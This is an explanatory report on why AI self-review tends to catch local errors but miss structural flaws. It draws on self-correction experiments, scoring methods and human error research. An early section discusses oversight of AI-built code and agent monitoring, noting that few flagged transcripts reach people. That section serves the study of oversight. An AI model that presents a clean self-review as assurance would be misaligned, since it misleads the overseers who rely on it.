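# Why AI self-review finds small errors but misses structural ones

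## Self-review and how it is measured

In AI self-review, a model checks its own work. For example, a user asks a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude to write a program, a report or a research plan, then asks it to look for mistakes. Many users have the impression that this check finds local errors, such as wrong facts and faulty steps, more readily than structural flaws, such as a wrong plan, a missing requirement or a mistaken assumption. A local error is visible in one small part of the work, while a structural flaw is not visible in any single part. The evidence for this impression is mixed, and some of it depends heavily on how the experimenters chose to count results.

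The artifact is the finished work under review, the generator is the model that produced it, and the reviewer is whoever checks it. The reviewer may be the generator, the same model in another session, a different model or a person. In self-review in the strict sense, the generator checks the artifact in the session that produced it, with the whole conversation still in its context.

### Why it matters for oversight

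The companies that build the leading AI models now use those models to build their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*.

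Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). The share was below 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). To "lead" here means to do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the work that Anthropic measured ran entirely without people. A separate Claude model rated Claude's level of involvement, so the figure itself depends on a model's judgment of a model's work. At OpenAI, agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) put in 3.1 working days for every working day of human labor in the research organization by mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Over the preceding six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention.

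People cannot read everything that AI produces, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if engineers cannot check code as fast as Claude writes it. The company also monitors its agents' conduct, which is a different kind of review, and there too people see only a small share. IT之家 reported that the monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look and that about 50 of them reach a person.

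Self-review is the easiest check to run because it takes one more request and no human time. But if it misses faults in plans and assumptions, a clean result gives people unwarranted confidence in work that no one else has read. Anthropic already has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes to its code before they merge. This isn't strictly self-review, because the review is a separate step from writing the code, but Claude now both writes and reviews most changes.

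### What happens when a user types "check your work"

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Training sets the billions of numbers inside it, called weights, and they don't change while people use the model. Given some text, the function computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the function again on the longer text, repeating this for each token in the reply. The model can later write that an earlier line was wrong, and an agent can go back and edit a file, but the earlier line stays in the text used to compute the next token's probabilities.

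That text is the context. It holds the developer's instructions, the user's requests, the model's own replies, any documents the user has supplied and the output of any tools the model has run. A session is one such conversation from beginning to end. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), an experiment on where a review should take place, Song estimates that a typical production session contains more than 50,000 tokens and the finished artifact 5,000 or fewer. So by the end of a session, most of the context is the history of the work. A new session starts without any of this, and the model has no record of the earlier conversation unless a person or software copies something across.

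When the user types "check your work", the software adds those words to the end of the conversation, and the same weights process the same text plus one new line. The model generates the review the same way it generated the artifact, without a separate checking faculty.

Self-review can still be useful. When the model wrote line 10 of a program, line 200 did not exist yet, but at review it can compare the two. It can also check its work against the user's original requirements, which a reviewer who receives only the finished work cannot do. Much research on self-correction starts from the hypothesis that recognizing an error is easier than avoiding it.

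Whatever led the generator astray is also still present during self-review. If it misread the task in its second reply, that reading remains in the context as settled, along with the reasons given for it, and the weights that made it seem plausible have not changed. Song proposes that this history anchors the review, so that the model defends its choices instead of examining them. One way to test this hypothesis is to run the review in a new session, which removes the conversation but keeps the weights. Using a different model changes the weights as well.

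### Detecting, locating and correcting

Checking one's work involves several tasks. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) separates them with definitions suited to mathematics problems. The model writes a solution in numbered steps, and its final answer either matches the known correct answer or does not.

- Detection is saying whether the solution is correct, given the problem and the solution.
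- Localization is naming the step where the first error occurs, given a solution that is in fact wrong.
- Correction is producing a new solution that reaches the right answer, with or without being told where the error lies.

Li's prompt for the ordinary case, "Please verify your previous solution and correct any errors", asks the model to detect, locate and repair errors all at once. If the answer is still wrong afterwards, the outcome alone isn't enough to tell which task failed. The model may have noticed no error, noticed one but identified the wrong step, or found the right step but repaired it incorrectly.

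Other experiments separate the tasks by doing one of them for the model. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, told models where the mistake was and tested only whether they could correct it. Models were much better at correcting mistakes than at finding them. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) describes a test that gives the model a correct reference solution and asks it to find the first wrong step in a student's attempt, which turns out to be a separate skill from knowing the answer.

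A model can even correct errors it doesn't detect. One model in Li's experiment recognized about a tenth of its wrong answers as wrong, but corrected more than a quarter of them when told to verify. It probably solved the problems again and did better the second time. That is a good way to fix a short arithmetic problem, but it is much less attractive for a long report or a large program, where starting again takes as much work as the first attempt and introduces new mistakes.

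Published work often uses the name "self-correction" for several different procedures. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues describe a common procedure with three stages: an initial response, feedback on it and a refined response. They identify the feedback as the bottleneck. Some methods skip the feedback and go straight to a rewrite. Some use a different model for the later stages, which cannot show whether a model can improve its own work.

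Their survey also identifies two ways an experiment can make self-correction look more effective than it is. The experiment can start with a weak prompt that produces a poor first response, so that almost any second attempt looks like progress. It can also use an answer key to have the model revise only its wrong answers. The model then doesn't have to detect its own errors, as it would outside the laboratory, where there is no answer key.

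Li's definition of localization assumes that an error has a location, as a wrong multiplication does. A requirement that the generator omitted has no location, so a reviewer can report it only by comparing the whole artifact with what the user wanted.

### Precision, recall and F1

When an artifact contains several errors, a single verdict of right or wrong is too coarse. Instead, the reviewer returns a list of findings, which the experimenter compares with the known errors. For example, a reviewer might make 5 findings on an artifact with 5 known errors, and 2 of those findings might be right.

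- Precision is the share of findings that are right: 2 out of 5, or 40%.
- Recall is the share of known errors that the reviewer found: 2 out of 5, or 40%.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 2 × 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.4, or 40%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either one is low. A reviewer cannot get a high F1 by objecting to every line, which would give high recall but low precision, or by reporting only the one error it is sure of.

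Quite different reviewers can have the same F1. If another reviewer makes 10 findings on the same artifact and 3 are right, precision falls to 30%, recall rises to 60%, and F1 is again 40%. Someone checking code that will control a medical device would probably accept the seven false alarms to catch the third error, but someone with a hundred documents to clear by the evening might not.

None of these measures accounts for severity, meaning how much harm an error does. If a reviewer finds four misspelled names but misses the mistaken assumption on which the whole artifact rests, its recall is 80%. A single overall score is therefore nearly useless for comparing how well a reviewer finds local and structural errors, and the experimenter has to report recall separately for each kind.

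Li's detection rate is the share of wrong solutions that a model identified as wrong. Because the test used only wrong solutions, a model that answered "incorrect" every time would score 100%. The rate is a form of recall, reported without precision, so it does not account for false alarms. Correction rates measured only on wrong solutions also miss cases in which a model "corrects" a right answer into a wrong one. Tyen and colleagues note that this often happens when models attempt self-correction.

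### Planted and natural errors

To compute recall, the experimenter has to know every error in the artifact, or at least a fixed set of them. One way to do this is to plant the errors. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 generate 30 artifacts (ten Python programs, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts) and inserted five errors into each, one for each item in the review prompt: factual accuracy, internal consistency, fitness for the intended setting, the risk that a reader would misunderstand, and completeness. The 150 planted errors had three grades of severity. Every reviewing arrangement faced the same 150, so differences between arrangements cannot come from some having easier errors to find.

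Song's program matched each finding to a planted error by line number (within five lines), the number of words their descriptions shared and whether the error types agreed. It counted a finding that matched nothing as false. But the generator may well have made other errors in the artifacts, and correctly reporting one of those would lower a reviewer's measured precision. Low precision in a study with planted errors is therefore partly a result of the scoring.

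A deeper limitation of planted errors is that the experimenter introduces them by altering the artifact, so they don't come from mistaken reasoning by the generator. The conversation may even contain the correct version, depending on how the experimenter rebuilds the session. Planted errors can show whether a reviewer notices a given fault under given conditions, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a model notices a mistake produced by its own reasoning.

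*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) uses a variant that comes somewhat closer to self-review, although the experimenter still chooses the mistake. The model receives a wrong answer or faulty reasoning and has to work from there to the right answer. The benchmark uses a grading prompt to check whether the model backtracked, admitted the mistake, reasoned correctly and got the answer right.

Natural errors are the ones the generator makes unaided. Tyen and colleagues collected logical mistakes that models had made, and Li gave 500 school mathematics problems to each of three models, then tested each model on its own wrong solutions. Self-review would have to catch these errors in practice, but they are harder to collect and compare. Recognizing them requires an answer key, which favors mathematics and other subjects with one right answer, and if the key covers only the final answer, a solution that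 reached it by bad reasoning is counted as correct. Good models also make few errors. The strongest of Li's three models, all small or old by the standards of 2026, got 30 problems wrong, and the 95% confidence interval on its correction rate ran from 6% to 35%. Because each model reviewed different mistakes, a lower correction rate may mean that the model was a worse reviewer or only that its errors were harder.

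Li's correction prompt refers to "your previous solution", while the detection prompt presents the solution without attributing it to anyone. If models treat their own work differently from other people's, the two prompts do not measure the same kind of review.

Companies can also find natural errors in their own past incidents. Anthropic examined bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai and estimated that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of them beforehand. Anthropic attributes that code to its engineers, so the figure does not measure self-review. The method is useful because it counts errors that did real damage, but it cannot count errors that have yet to cause any. The estimate also does not show how many false alarms the review would have raised.

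Structural flaws are hard to study with either design. An experimenter can plant a wrong number by changing a digit, but planting a wrong plan means rebuilding the artifact so that every part agrees with the mistake. The flaw then has no obvious line number to match against a reviewer's complaint. Natural structural flaws are plentiful in real projects, but somebody has to recognize them first, and no answer key exists for a research project's plan.

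## Small errors and structural flaws

Both kinds of fault can occur in a short program. Suppose a model has written a program that reads files a customer downloads from a bank, with one payment per row, and enters each payment in the customer's accounts.

The program has a local error in how it reads dates. The bank puts the day first, so 03/04/2026 is 3 April, but one line of code reads the month first and enters the payment under 4 March. The program's documentation gives the format correctly.

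The structural flaw is in how the program handles duplicates. Downloaded files often overlap, and a payment that appears in two of them should count only once. The program therefore treats any two payments with the same date and amount as duplicates and drops the second. Each line works as intended, the comments describe the code accurately, and an automated test confirms that importing a file a second time changes nothing. But if two customers each pay €40 on the same day, the program records only one of the payments.

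### Span, conflict and repair

Three tests separate the two faults. The first is span, which is how much a reviewer must see at once to notice the fault. For the swapped date, the line of code and one row of the bank's file are enough. The duplicate rule also takes up only a line or two, and a reader who knows about payments may suspect it immediately. But to confirm the suspicion, the reader has to look beyond the rule itself to find out whether two real payments can share a date and an amount, and whether another part of the program sets dropped payments aside for a person to check.

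Conflict refers to what a fault contradicts, either the author's own plan or the purpose the plan should serve. The date line contradicts the plan. The duplicate rule follows the plan exactly but contradicts the purpose, which is to keep a complete record of payments. Comparing the code with its documentation would expose the date error but not the duplicate rule, because the documentation contains the same rule. When the author is a model, "plan" means the approach set down in the conversation, the comments and the documentation, and need not refer to anything inside the model.

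Computer-checked mathematics makes it unusually easy to distinguish a faulty step in a proof from a proof of the wrong statement. In October 2026 OpenAI released manuscripts by one of its models on 372 mathematics problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports complete certificates for 42% of the results, written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A certificate rules out a faulty step between the assumptions and the conclusion. But four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. If one didn't, its proof would correctly prove something else, and checking the steps wouldn't reveal that.

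Repair is how much of the artifact someone must redo to fix an error. Correcting the date only requires swapping two codes in one line, but correcting the duplicate rule requires another way to identify a payment, such as the bank's reference number. The program then has to extract that number, store it with every payment, and handle older records that lack one. If the bank's files don't include reference numbers, the author has to devise a different method, perhaps comparing how many identical rows each file contains for each day.

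*What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) describes a category close to structural flaws, "larger defects", which a reviewer cannot pin to a single small set of lines. These typically involve functions that are missing or wrongly implemented, and fixing them often takes additional code or larger changes to the existing solution.

The three tests usually agree. When they don't, this report classifies the error by its span, because the claim it examines is about what a reviewer notices.

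### What "structural" does not mean

A structural flaw is not always severe. The duplicate rule may never harm a freelancer who sends three invoices a month, all for different amounts. But if a landlord's twelve tenants each pay €900 on the first of the month, the rule keeps one payment and drops the other eleven, which omits €9,900 every month.

The date error varies in the same way. A strict program would reject 25/04/2026 because there is no month 25, and the user would soon find out. The program accepts dates up to the twelfth of each month without warning, but records them wrongly unless the day and month are the same number, as in 5 May. This affects 132 days a year. If swapping the two codes puts some payments in the wrong tax year, the tax return will be false.

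Mäntylä and Lassenius left impact out of their classification because they thought a defect's impact and its technical type belonged on different scales. They knew of no research that linked the two. But developers told them that memory leaks, where a program fails to release memory it no longer needs, can cause severe problems, and a leak can come from a single forgotten instruction.

Being hard to find is not part of the definition of "structural". If it were, the claim that reviewers miss structural flaws would be true by definition, and no experiment could test it. Some structural flaws are obvious. If a program imported payments but gave the user no way to view them, the user would notice within a minute. Some small errors are hard to find, and everyone might miss one wrong digit in a long table of exchange rates.

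Omissions can be local too. Mäntylä and Lassenius describe an earlier scheme that classifies defects along three separate dimensions: whether something is absent or wrongly present, what the defect is technically, and how it affects the user. A line that divides by a number without first checking for zero is missing a check, but the omission is visible in the line itself. The duplicate rule is wrong even though nothing is missing from it.

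The word "structure" can mislead anyone who uses figures from code-review research. Mäntylä and Lassenius classify structural defects under "evolvability", meaning how easily people can understand and change the code, and separate them from defects that may make the program fail. Their structural defects include functions placed in the wrong module, duplicated code and code that never runs. A further subgroup, "solution approach", covers cases where the reviewer would have implemented the same thing differently, for example by using a ready-made function. These defects matter to whoever maintains the program. In one experiment that Mäntylä and Lassenius cite, adding features to the less well-organized of two equivalent systems took 28% longer.

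But the duplicate rule would not count as structural in that classification, because it changes what the program does. If the fault were in the written requirements or design, the classification would exclude it. So a finding that reviewers catch many "structural" defects may mean that they are good at spotting untidy code, which is not evidence that they notice unsound plans.

### Hard cases

The October release of mathematics also included an error that doesn't fit the definition neatly. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 6 October and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two dependent papers used.

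A plus where a minus belongs is about as small as an error can be. If the sign went wrong in one step of a calculation, a reader can find the error by redoing that step, and it conflicts with the plan, which was to calculate correctly. The error is therefore local by span and by conflict. It is not local by the repair test, because the argument no longer works once the sign is corrected, even though the correction takes one keystroke.

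It makes more sense to count two faults here. The wrong sign is a local error that happened to be fatal. The proof strategy is a structural flaw, because it seemed to succeed only because the sign was wrong. A reviewer who corrected the sign but kept the conclusion would have found the local error and missed the structural one.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to fixing one obsolete citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that it was not surprising for an error to cascade into three manuscripts, and that he suspected more errors would turn up. The three withdrawals reflect only what people had found after one day, so they can't be used to calculate any reviewer's recall.

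A wrong unit used throughout a program is also hard to classify. Suppose the bank gives amounts in cents and the import program reads them as euros, so that a €40 payment becomes €4,000. The error affects every total and report, but it isn't structural, because a reviewer can find it by comparing one row of the file with the bank's description of the format. If fifty lines of code repeat the assumption, the repair takes longer but is still mechanical. An experimenter has to decide whether to count this as one error or fifty, because the choice would greatly change the recall score of a reviewer who spots it.

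Suppose instead that the importing part correctly stores amounts in cents, but the reporting part treats them as euros. Each part is sound by itself, so only someone who reads both will notice the mismatch. By span this is a structural flaw, even though the repair may be a single division by 100. The author meant the parts to work together, so a careful reader can establish from the program alone that the mismatch contradicts the plan, whereas establishing that the duplicate rule is wrong requires some knowledge of payments.

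A missing requirement is a structural flaw in terms of how much a reviewer must read to find it, even if the fix is small. If the user asked for refunds to be subtracted and the program ignores them, ten lines might fix this, but a reviewer has to read the whole program to be sure that nothing handles refunds.

Missing refund support is harder to catch if the user plainly needs it but never mentioned it. Comparing the program with the request won't reveal the omission, and people may reasonably disagree about whether the program or the request is at fault.

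### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Psychologists drew a similar distinction long before language models existed. The British psychologist James Reason began studying human error in the early 1970s. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of Reason's book *A Life in Error*, gives his working definition of an error as a planned sequence of mental or physical activities that fails to reach its goal for reasons other than chance.

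That can happen in two ways. The plan may be right but the actions go wrong, as with the teapot, or the actions may follow an inadequate plan. Reason called the second kind of failure a mistake. He thought mistakes were much harder to detect than failures of execution, and added that even once detected they "can be a matter of debate".

*Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) links Reason's terms to three stages of an action, using a coffee machine as an example.

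- A slip is a failure of execution. The person automatically pours in milk instead of water.
- A lapse is a failure of memory between planning and acting. The person forgets to make the coffee, or forgets that it is ready.
- A mistake is a failure of planning. The person boils the water before putting it in the machine, exactly as intended.

In 1981, Donald Norman published a classification of slips based on whether the trouble arose in forming an intention, activating a habitual pattern of action or triggering that pattern. Blavier and colleagues match Norman's errors in forming an intention to Reason's mistakes, and the other two groups to Reason's slips, so Norman's use of "slip" is broader than Reason's. Norman's analysis supplies the reasoning behind the conflict test. A person can notice a slip because what they are doing differs from what they intended, but during a mistake action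 and intention agree, so there is no such difference to notice.

The swapped date corresponds to a slip and the duplicate rule to a mistake. In a later scheme, Reason divided mistakes by whether the person applied a ready-made solution or had to work out a new one. Dropping repeated rows is a standard way to clean data, so the duplicate rule would probably be a rule-based mistake, in which a familiar solution is applied where it doesn't fit.

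The correspondence is only approximate, because Reason's terms describe how an error arose, while "local" and "structural" describe a fault in the finished artifact. Blavier and colleagues cite Erik Hollnagel's similar distinction between an error's "phenotype", which is what an observer can see, and its "genotype", which is its cause. One phenotype can have several genotypes. If the programmer who wrote the import program had believed that the bank wrote the month first, the faulty date line would be a mistake in Reason's sense. It would still be a local error, since one row dated 25/04/2026 would expose it.

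Lapses fit the distinction between small errors and structural flaws least well. A programmer who plans ten features and forgets to build one has made no planning error, but the program lacks a requirement, which is a structural flaw. Findings about how well people detect their own slips and mistakes therefore bear only indirectly on the claim about AI, even if models resemble people.

### The claim in a form that evidence could refute

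The title's claim can be tested by checking whether a model reviewing its own work finds a smaller share of structural flaws than of local errors of equal severity. The claim would be false if the model found an equal or larger share of the structural flaws. It could be true even if self-review were poor at finding local errors, for example if a model caught 30% of them and 10% of the structural flaws.

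Equal severity matters because a reviewer may focus more on faults that do more harm. For example, a reviewer might find 80% of severe faults and 40% of mild ones, whether they are local or structural. If an experimenter gave it 50 local errors, 40 of them severe, and 50 structural flaws, 10 of them severe, it would find 36 of the local errors (72%) and 24 of the structural flaws (48%). The gap of 24 percentage points would come entirely from the difference in severity. In the bank example, the experimenter could match severity by picking files in which the swapped dates and the duplicate rule distort the month's accounts by the same sum.

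Someone also has to classify the faults and grade their severity before seeing which ones the reviewer found. Otherwise, they may be tempted to call a fault structural because the reviewer missed it. People can classify faults consistently in at least some settings. In the code-review study, two researchers independently classified 95 evolvability defects and agreed on 82% of them. People will probably disagree more about whether a plan is sound than about whether a function is in the wrong module.

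Structural findings also need their own scoring rule. A comment like "Duplicate handling could be more robust" is too vague to count. A fair rule might require the reviewer to name the assumption and describe a case where it fails, such as two tenants paying the same rent on the same day.

Small samples can mislead. With 25 faults of each kind and a true recall of 50% for both, chance would produce a gap of 28 points or more about one time in fifteen. The artifacts must also be large enough to contain structural flaws. Mäntylä and Lassenius found no "larger defects" in their student reviews, probably because the students' program was small. A school mathematics problem has even less room for such defects.

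Even if self-review reliably finds a larger share of local errors than of structural flaws, self-review may not be the cause, since structural flaws may be harder for every reviewer to find. Suppose self-review finds 70% of local errors and 40% of structural flaws, and a separate reviewer finds 75% and 45% of the same faults. Self-review does miss more structural flaws, but the separate reviewer has the same 30-point gap, so reviewing one's own work cannot have caused it. If the separate reviewer had found 70% of both, the gap would be specific to self-review, and changing the reviewer would be worth the effort.

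## Why people miss design flaws in their own work

Psychologists studied how people check their own work long before anyone asked a language model to check its own. Their main explanation for missed structural flaws is based on what people compare their work with when they look for errors, rather than on pride or carelessness.

### The mismatch argument

To notice an error, a person has to compare what happened with something else, such as an intention, an expected result or a rule. If the two differ, the person may realize something has gone wrong. Norman and Reason built on this idea, as did Abigail Sellen, who studied how people detect everyday errors.

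Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, describes a slip by an airline captain. Air traffic control had cleared him to descend to 8,000 feet, and he understood the clearance. He meant to enter 8,000 in the altitude alert window but entered 3,000. He needed no further information to notice the slip, because he knew the right number and had the wrong one in front of him.

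Another captain in Alexander's collection made a mistake instead. He wanted to avoid flaring (raising the nose just before touchdown) too early, so he waited for the automated callouts at 30 and 20 feet. He didn't realize the system omits them if the aircraft descends through those heights too quickly. He did what he had planned, so he saw nothing wrong in his own actions, and the aircraft landed very hard.

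Mistakes that give no warning come to light only through their results or through someone else. Blavier and colleagues report Sellen's conclusion that noticing a mismatch without any cue from the surroundings exposes slips but not mistakes. People discover mistakes when something physically stops them from continuing, or when outside information contradicts what they expected. In a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, Reason points out that the ideal plan for reaching a goal isn't always obvious, so mistakes "can pass unnoticed for long periods".

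Results don't always help either. According to Sellen, people can catch an error from its result only if they expected a particular result, can perceive what happened, pay enough attention to it, and connect the surprise with something they did. The bank program, for example, drops payments with the same date and amount as another. A landlord who expects twelve rents of €900 and sees one will investigate. A shopkeeper with hundreds of payments a month may have no exact total in mind and may blame the shortfall on slow trade. Anyone who reviews the program before it has handled real payments has only the results of the tests its author thought to write.

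Omissions leave no action to compare with the intention. Blavier and colleagues describe them as harder to detect than any other error, even though Reason counted them among failures of execution, which should make them easy to catch. This matters for missing requirements, which can begin as simple forgetting.

The argument has a weak step, because people usually hold several intentions at once. The programmer who wrote the duplicate rule also wanted a complete record of payments, so comparing the plan with that intention would reveal a mismatch. Blavier and colleagues acknowledge that someone may recall an intention before acting on it, realize that it conflicts with other commitments, and change it.

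The argument explains why mistakes escape the comparison that people make more or less automatically as they act, but it doesn't establish that a deliberate comparison would fail too. The same logic applies to any reviewer, human or not, that takes the plan as its standard, because it will pass work that follows a bad plan. Experiments are needed to find out how often people look beyond the plan.

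### Statistics problems and database searches

Some of the first experiments designed purely to study error detection used statistics problems. Allwood and Montgomery (1982), in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, asked ten people to think aloud while solving two problems, and told ten to check each step in various ways after completing it. While solving the problems, people detected 25 of 56 errors (45%), and about half of those 25 were computational. The checking instructions led them to eliminate nine errors.

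These figures don't establish that people catch wrong sums more readily than wrong methods. If half of all 56 errors were computational, people caught both kinds at the same rate. The participants' comments as they worked are more informative. They most often caught an error because a calculation had produced an extreme value. They also tended to follow the checking instructions in a routine or superficial way.

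Alexander summarizes a later experiment by Allwood, published in 1984, in which sixteen people thought aloud while solving two statistics problems. They detected 69% of their errors overall, including 87% of execution errors, which correspond to slips, but only 52% of errors in the solution method, which correspond to mistakes.

People also caught the two kinds of error differently. They directly identified 64% of the execution errors but only 23% of the method errors. For another 22% and 26% respectively, something puzzled them before they could say what was wrong. They caught just 2% of the execution errors and 5% of the method errors through checks they began without any suspicion. These checks are the closest thing in the experiment to rereading finished work, although there were fewer errors left to find because people had already caught many along the way.

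Rizzo and colleagues repeated the exercise in 1987 with sixteen people searching a database. The participants made 1,277 errors and detected 1,097 of them, or 86%. In one of the two conditions, the task's difficulty varied over four sessions. In the other, participants had to find a different item in each session, but always in the same record. The researchers also separated rule-based mistakes from knowledge-based ones, in which people had to work out a solution for themselves.

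The table gives the share of their own errors that people failed to detect.

| Task | Slips and other execution errors | Rule-based mistakes | Knowledge-based mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allwood, statistics problems | 13% | 48% | not reported separately |
| Rizzo, database, varying difficulty | 16% | 14% | 18% |
| Rizzo, database, same record | 5% | 6% | 32% |

Allwood found a large gap, but Rizzo's first condition showed hardly any, and in both of Rizzo's conditions people detected rule-based mistakes about as easily as slips. The two experiments therefore gave conflicting results for rule-based mistakes, and the duplicate rule is probably a mistake of this kind.

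Rizzo's results do support the mismatch argument's account of how people find mistakes. In the first condition, people found 72% of their slips and lapses directly, but only 15% of their knowledge-based mistakes. They found 57% of the knowledge-based mistakes after becoming suspicious, compared with 4% of the slips and lapses. One plausible reason for the small gap in overall detection is that a database returns something after every search, so a bad plan soon produces a strange result. People rereading a finished report or research plan don't get this feedback.

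SKYbrary's *Human Error Types*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, gives average self-detection rates of 86% for errors in routine, skill-based actions (range 75–95%), 73% for rule-based errors (50–90%) and 70% for knowledge-based errors (50–80%). The ranges overlap heavily. The entry doesn't name the studies behind the averages, so they are only a rough guide.

In the same entry, the rates at which people both detected and corrected errors differ much more, at about 70%, 50% and 25%. If both sets of figures describe the same errors, people corrected roughly four in five of the skill-based errors they noticed, but only about one in three of the knowledge-based ones. Much of the trouble with bad plans would then come after detection, because a person who realizes that a plan is failing still has to work out why and think of a better one.

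Diary studies can make people look better at catching their own errors than they are, because a diary includes only errors that somebody noticed. *Detection of Everyday Errors* (Sellen, 1994) uses a diary study that had collected nearly 600 slips and mistakes. According to Alexander, 75 people took part, and only 15.6% of the errors needed another person to point them out. People noticed 39.5% from the outcome and 11.2% from the action itself. A participant who followed a bad plan for the whole study without realizing it would not have recorded it.

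### Proofreading

Proofreading experiments avoid that problem because the experimenters plant the errors. Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, gave 24 younger and 24 older adults four passages of about 350 words. Each passage contained eight spelling errors, eight grammar errors and eight errors of meaning, such as "smokers" and "nonsmokers" being swapped. Participants had seven minutes per passage.

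When errors were unmarked, participants found and corrected 76% of spelling errors, 63% of grammar errors and 39% of errors of meaning. Overall accuracy rose from 59% to 83% when the errors were marked in bold italics, so finding them was a large part of the difficulty.

A reader can spot a misspelling by looking at a single word, but has to connect several words or sentences to notice an error in grammar or meaning. Shafto attributes the difference to the attention needed to make these connections. In Shafto's study, older adults spotted spelling errors as well as younger adults did but were worse at spotting errors in grammar and meaning, as one would expect if those errors demand more attention.

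Almost all of these errors are local, yet participants found a smaller share of them as the span of text needed to detect them grew, even though that span was still far shorter than a whole plan. Participants also missed most of the errors of meaning, although they had not written the passages and so had no intentions to protect and no memory of composing them. At least part of the difficulty with wider errors must therefore come from reading the text, whoever wrote it.

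Authorship might even make small errors harder to see. In *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, Harris and Perfetti (2016) planted misspellings in a 14-page biography of Al Gore adapted from Wikipedia and varied how easily a reader could guess the misspelled word. For example, "system" is easy to predict after "solar" but not after "cosmos". In all three experiments, readers missed more misspellings in predictable words. Authors already know what each sentence will say, so their own text should be the most predictable to them.

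Harris and Perfetti review contradictory research on how familiarity with a text affects proofreading. Two studies found that people proofread a passage faster and more accurately if they had read it before, while another found that familiarity made errors harder to detect. In related work, people who had typed out a passage became better at spotting its misspellings, but people who had written an essay based on it did not. These studies give no firm basis for saying that authors are worse than strangers at finding small errors.

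### Fixation and the first good idea

Fixation can prevent people from discovering a bad plan even after its results disagree with it, contrary to what the mismatch argument assumes. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, define fixation as a failure to revise an assessment or course of action despite opportunities to do so. This definition excludes people who had no evidence available against their plan, because they were only uninformed.

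A fixation usually begins with a judgment that is reasonable given the evidence at the time. As the situation changes, the person overlooks new evidence, dismisses it or reinterprets it to fit the old view. This is more likely in what Woods and Cook call garden-path problems, where strong early clues point to a plausible but wrong answer and weaker clues to the right one arrive later.

The best-known evidence comes from nuclear power. In 1984 David Woods published an analysis of how control-room crews handled simulated emergencies. According to Blavier and colleagues, it showed that operators easily detected their own errors of execution, but only an outsider with a "new mind" identified errors of diagnosis. Woods and Cook cite later work by Woods's group showing that breaking a fixation usually takes someone with a fresh point of view, though some crews may have recovered by themselves.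 Both findings come from the same line of research, so the later one isn't independent confirmation.

The operators worked in crews, so each had colleagues who could object. That was often not enough, presumably because everyone in the room had followed the same events and understood them the same way. Similarly, a reviewer who has followed a whole project may not see it any more freshly than its author does.

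*Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios* (Andersen et al., 2018) describes five crews of licensed operators in simulated emergencies that their written procedures didn't fully cover. The crews showed signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. Some operators also made errors by applying knowledge that was right for their own plant but not for the simulated one. Five crews are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the pattern matches a rule-based mistake.

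Psychologists call it the Einstellung effect when a familiar first solution keeps someone from finding a better one. In 2008, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet studied it by giving expert chess players positions with a familiar winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. Players who had found the familiar solution said they were looking for a better one, but recordings of their eye movements showed that they kept looking at squares that mattered to the solution they already had.

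The experiment shows that people can sincerely search for alternatives while their first idea still directs where they look. So when an author says they considered other approaches and found none, that is weak evidence that none exists. The experiment doesn't measure how well people detect a bad plan, because the players' first solution won the game.

Fixation is also the downside of persistence, which is a useful habit. Woods and Cook point out that someone who changes their mind at every new signal may never form a coherent picture of the situation. An author who reopened the whole plan at every doubt would never finish, so the aim can't be to eliminate persistence.

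### How writers revise their own drafts

Writing is a better test of structural revision than arithmetic, because an essay's argument can be badly organized even when every sentence is correct. *Revision Strategies of Student Writers and Experienced Adult Writers* (Sommers, 1980) compared 20 first-year students at Boston University and the University of Oklahoma with 20 experienced adult writers, including journalists, editors and academics. Each participant wrote an expressive, an explanatory and a persuasive essay, and rewrote each one twice. Sommers interviewed the writers after each final version.

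She classified every change by operation (deleting, substituting, adding or reordering) and by level (word, phrase, sentence or theme). By "theme" she meant the extended statement of one idea.

The students mostly deleted and replaced words, and rarely added or reordered anything. Their ideas changed only when they tried out two or three versions of an introduction. They noticed repeated words but not repeated ideas, so they would replace a word with a synonym and still make the same point twice. They stopped revising once they believed they had broken none of their teachers' rules, such as never beginning a sentence with a conjunction.

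The experienced writers also made most of their changes at the sentence level, mainly by adding and deleting, but they revised at every level and used all four operations. They described their main aim as finding the shape of the argument, and left most of the work on wording until later drafts. They also imagined a reader who was not yet persuaded, and revised where the draft would fail that reader. One writer deliberately waited a day or two because it was easier to change something after the initial fondness for it had faded.

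A writer who compares a draft only with what they meant to write will find misplaced words but can miss that the plan itself was wrong. They can discover this by comparing the draft with what a skeptical reader needs.

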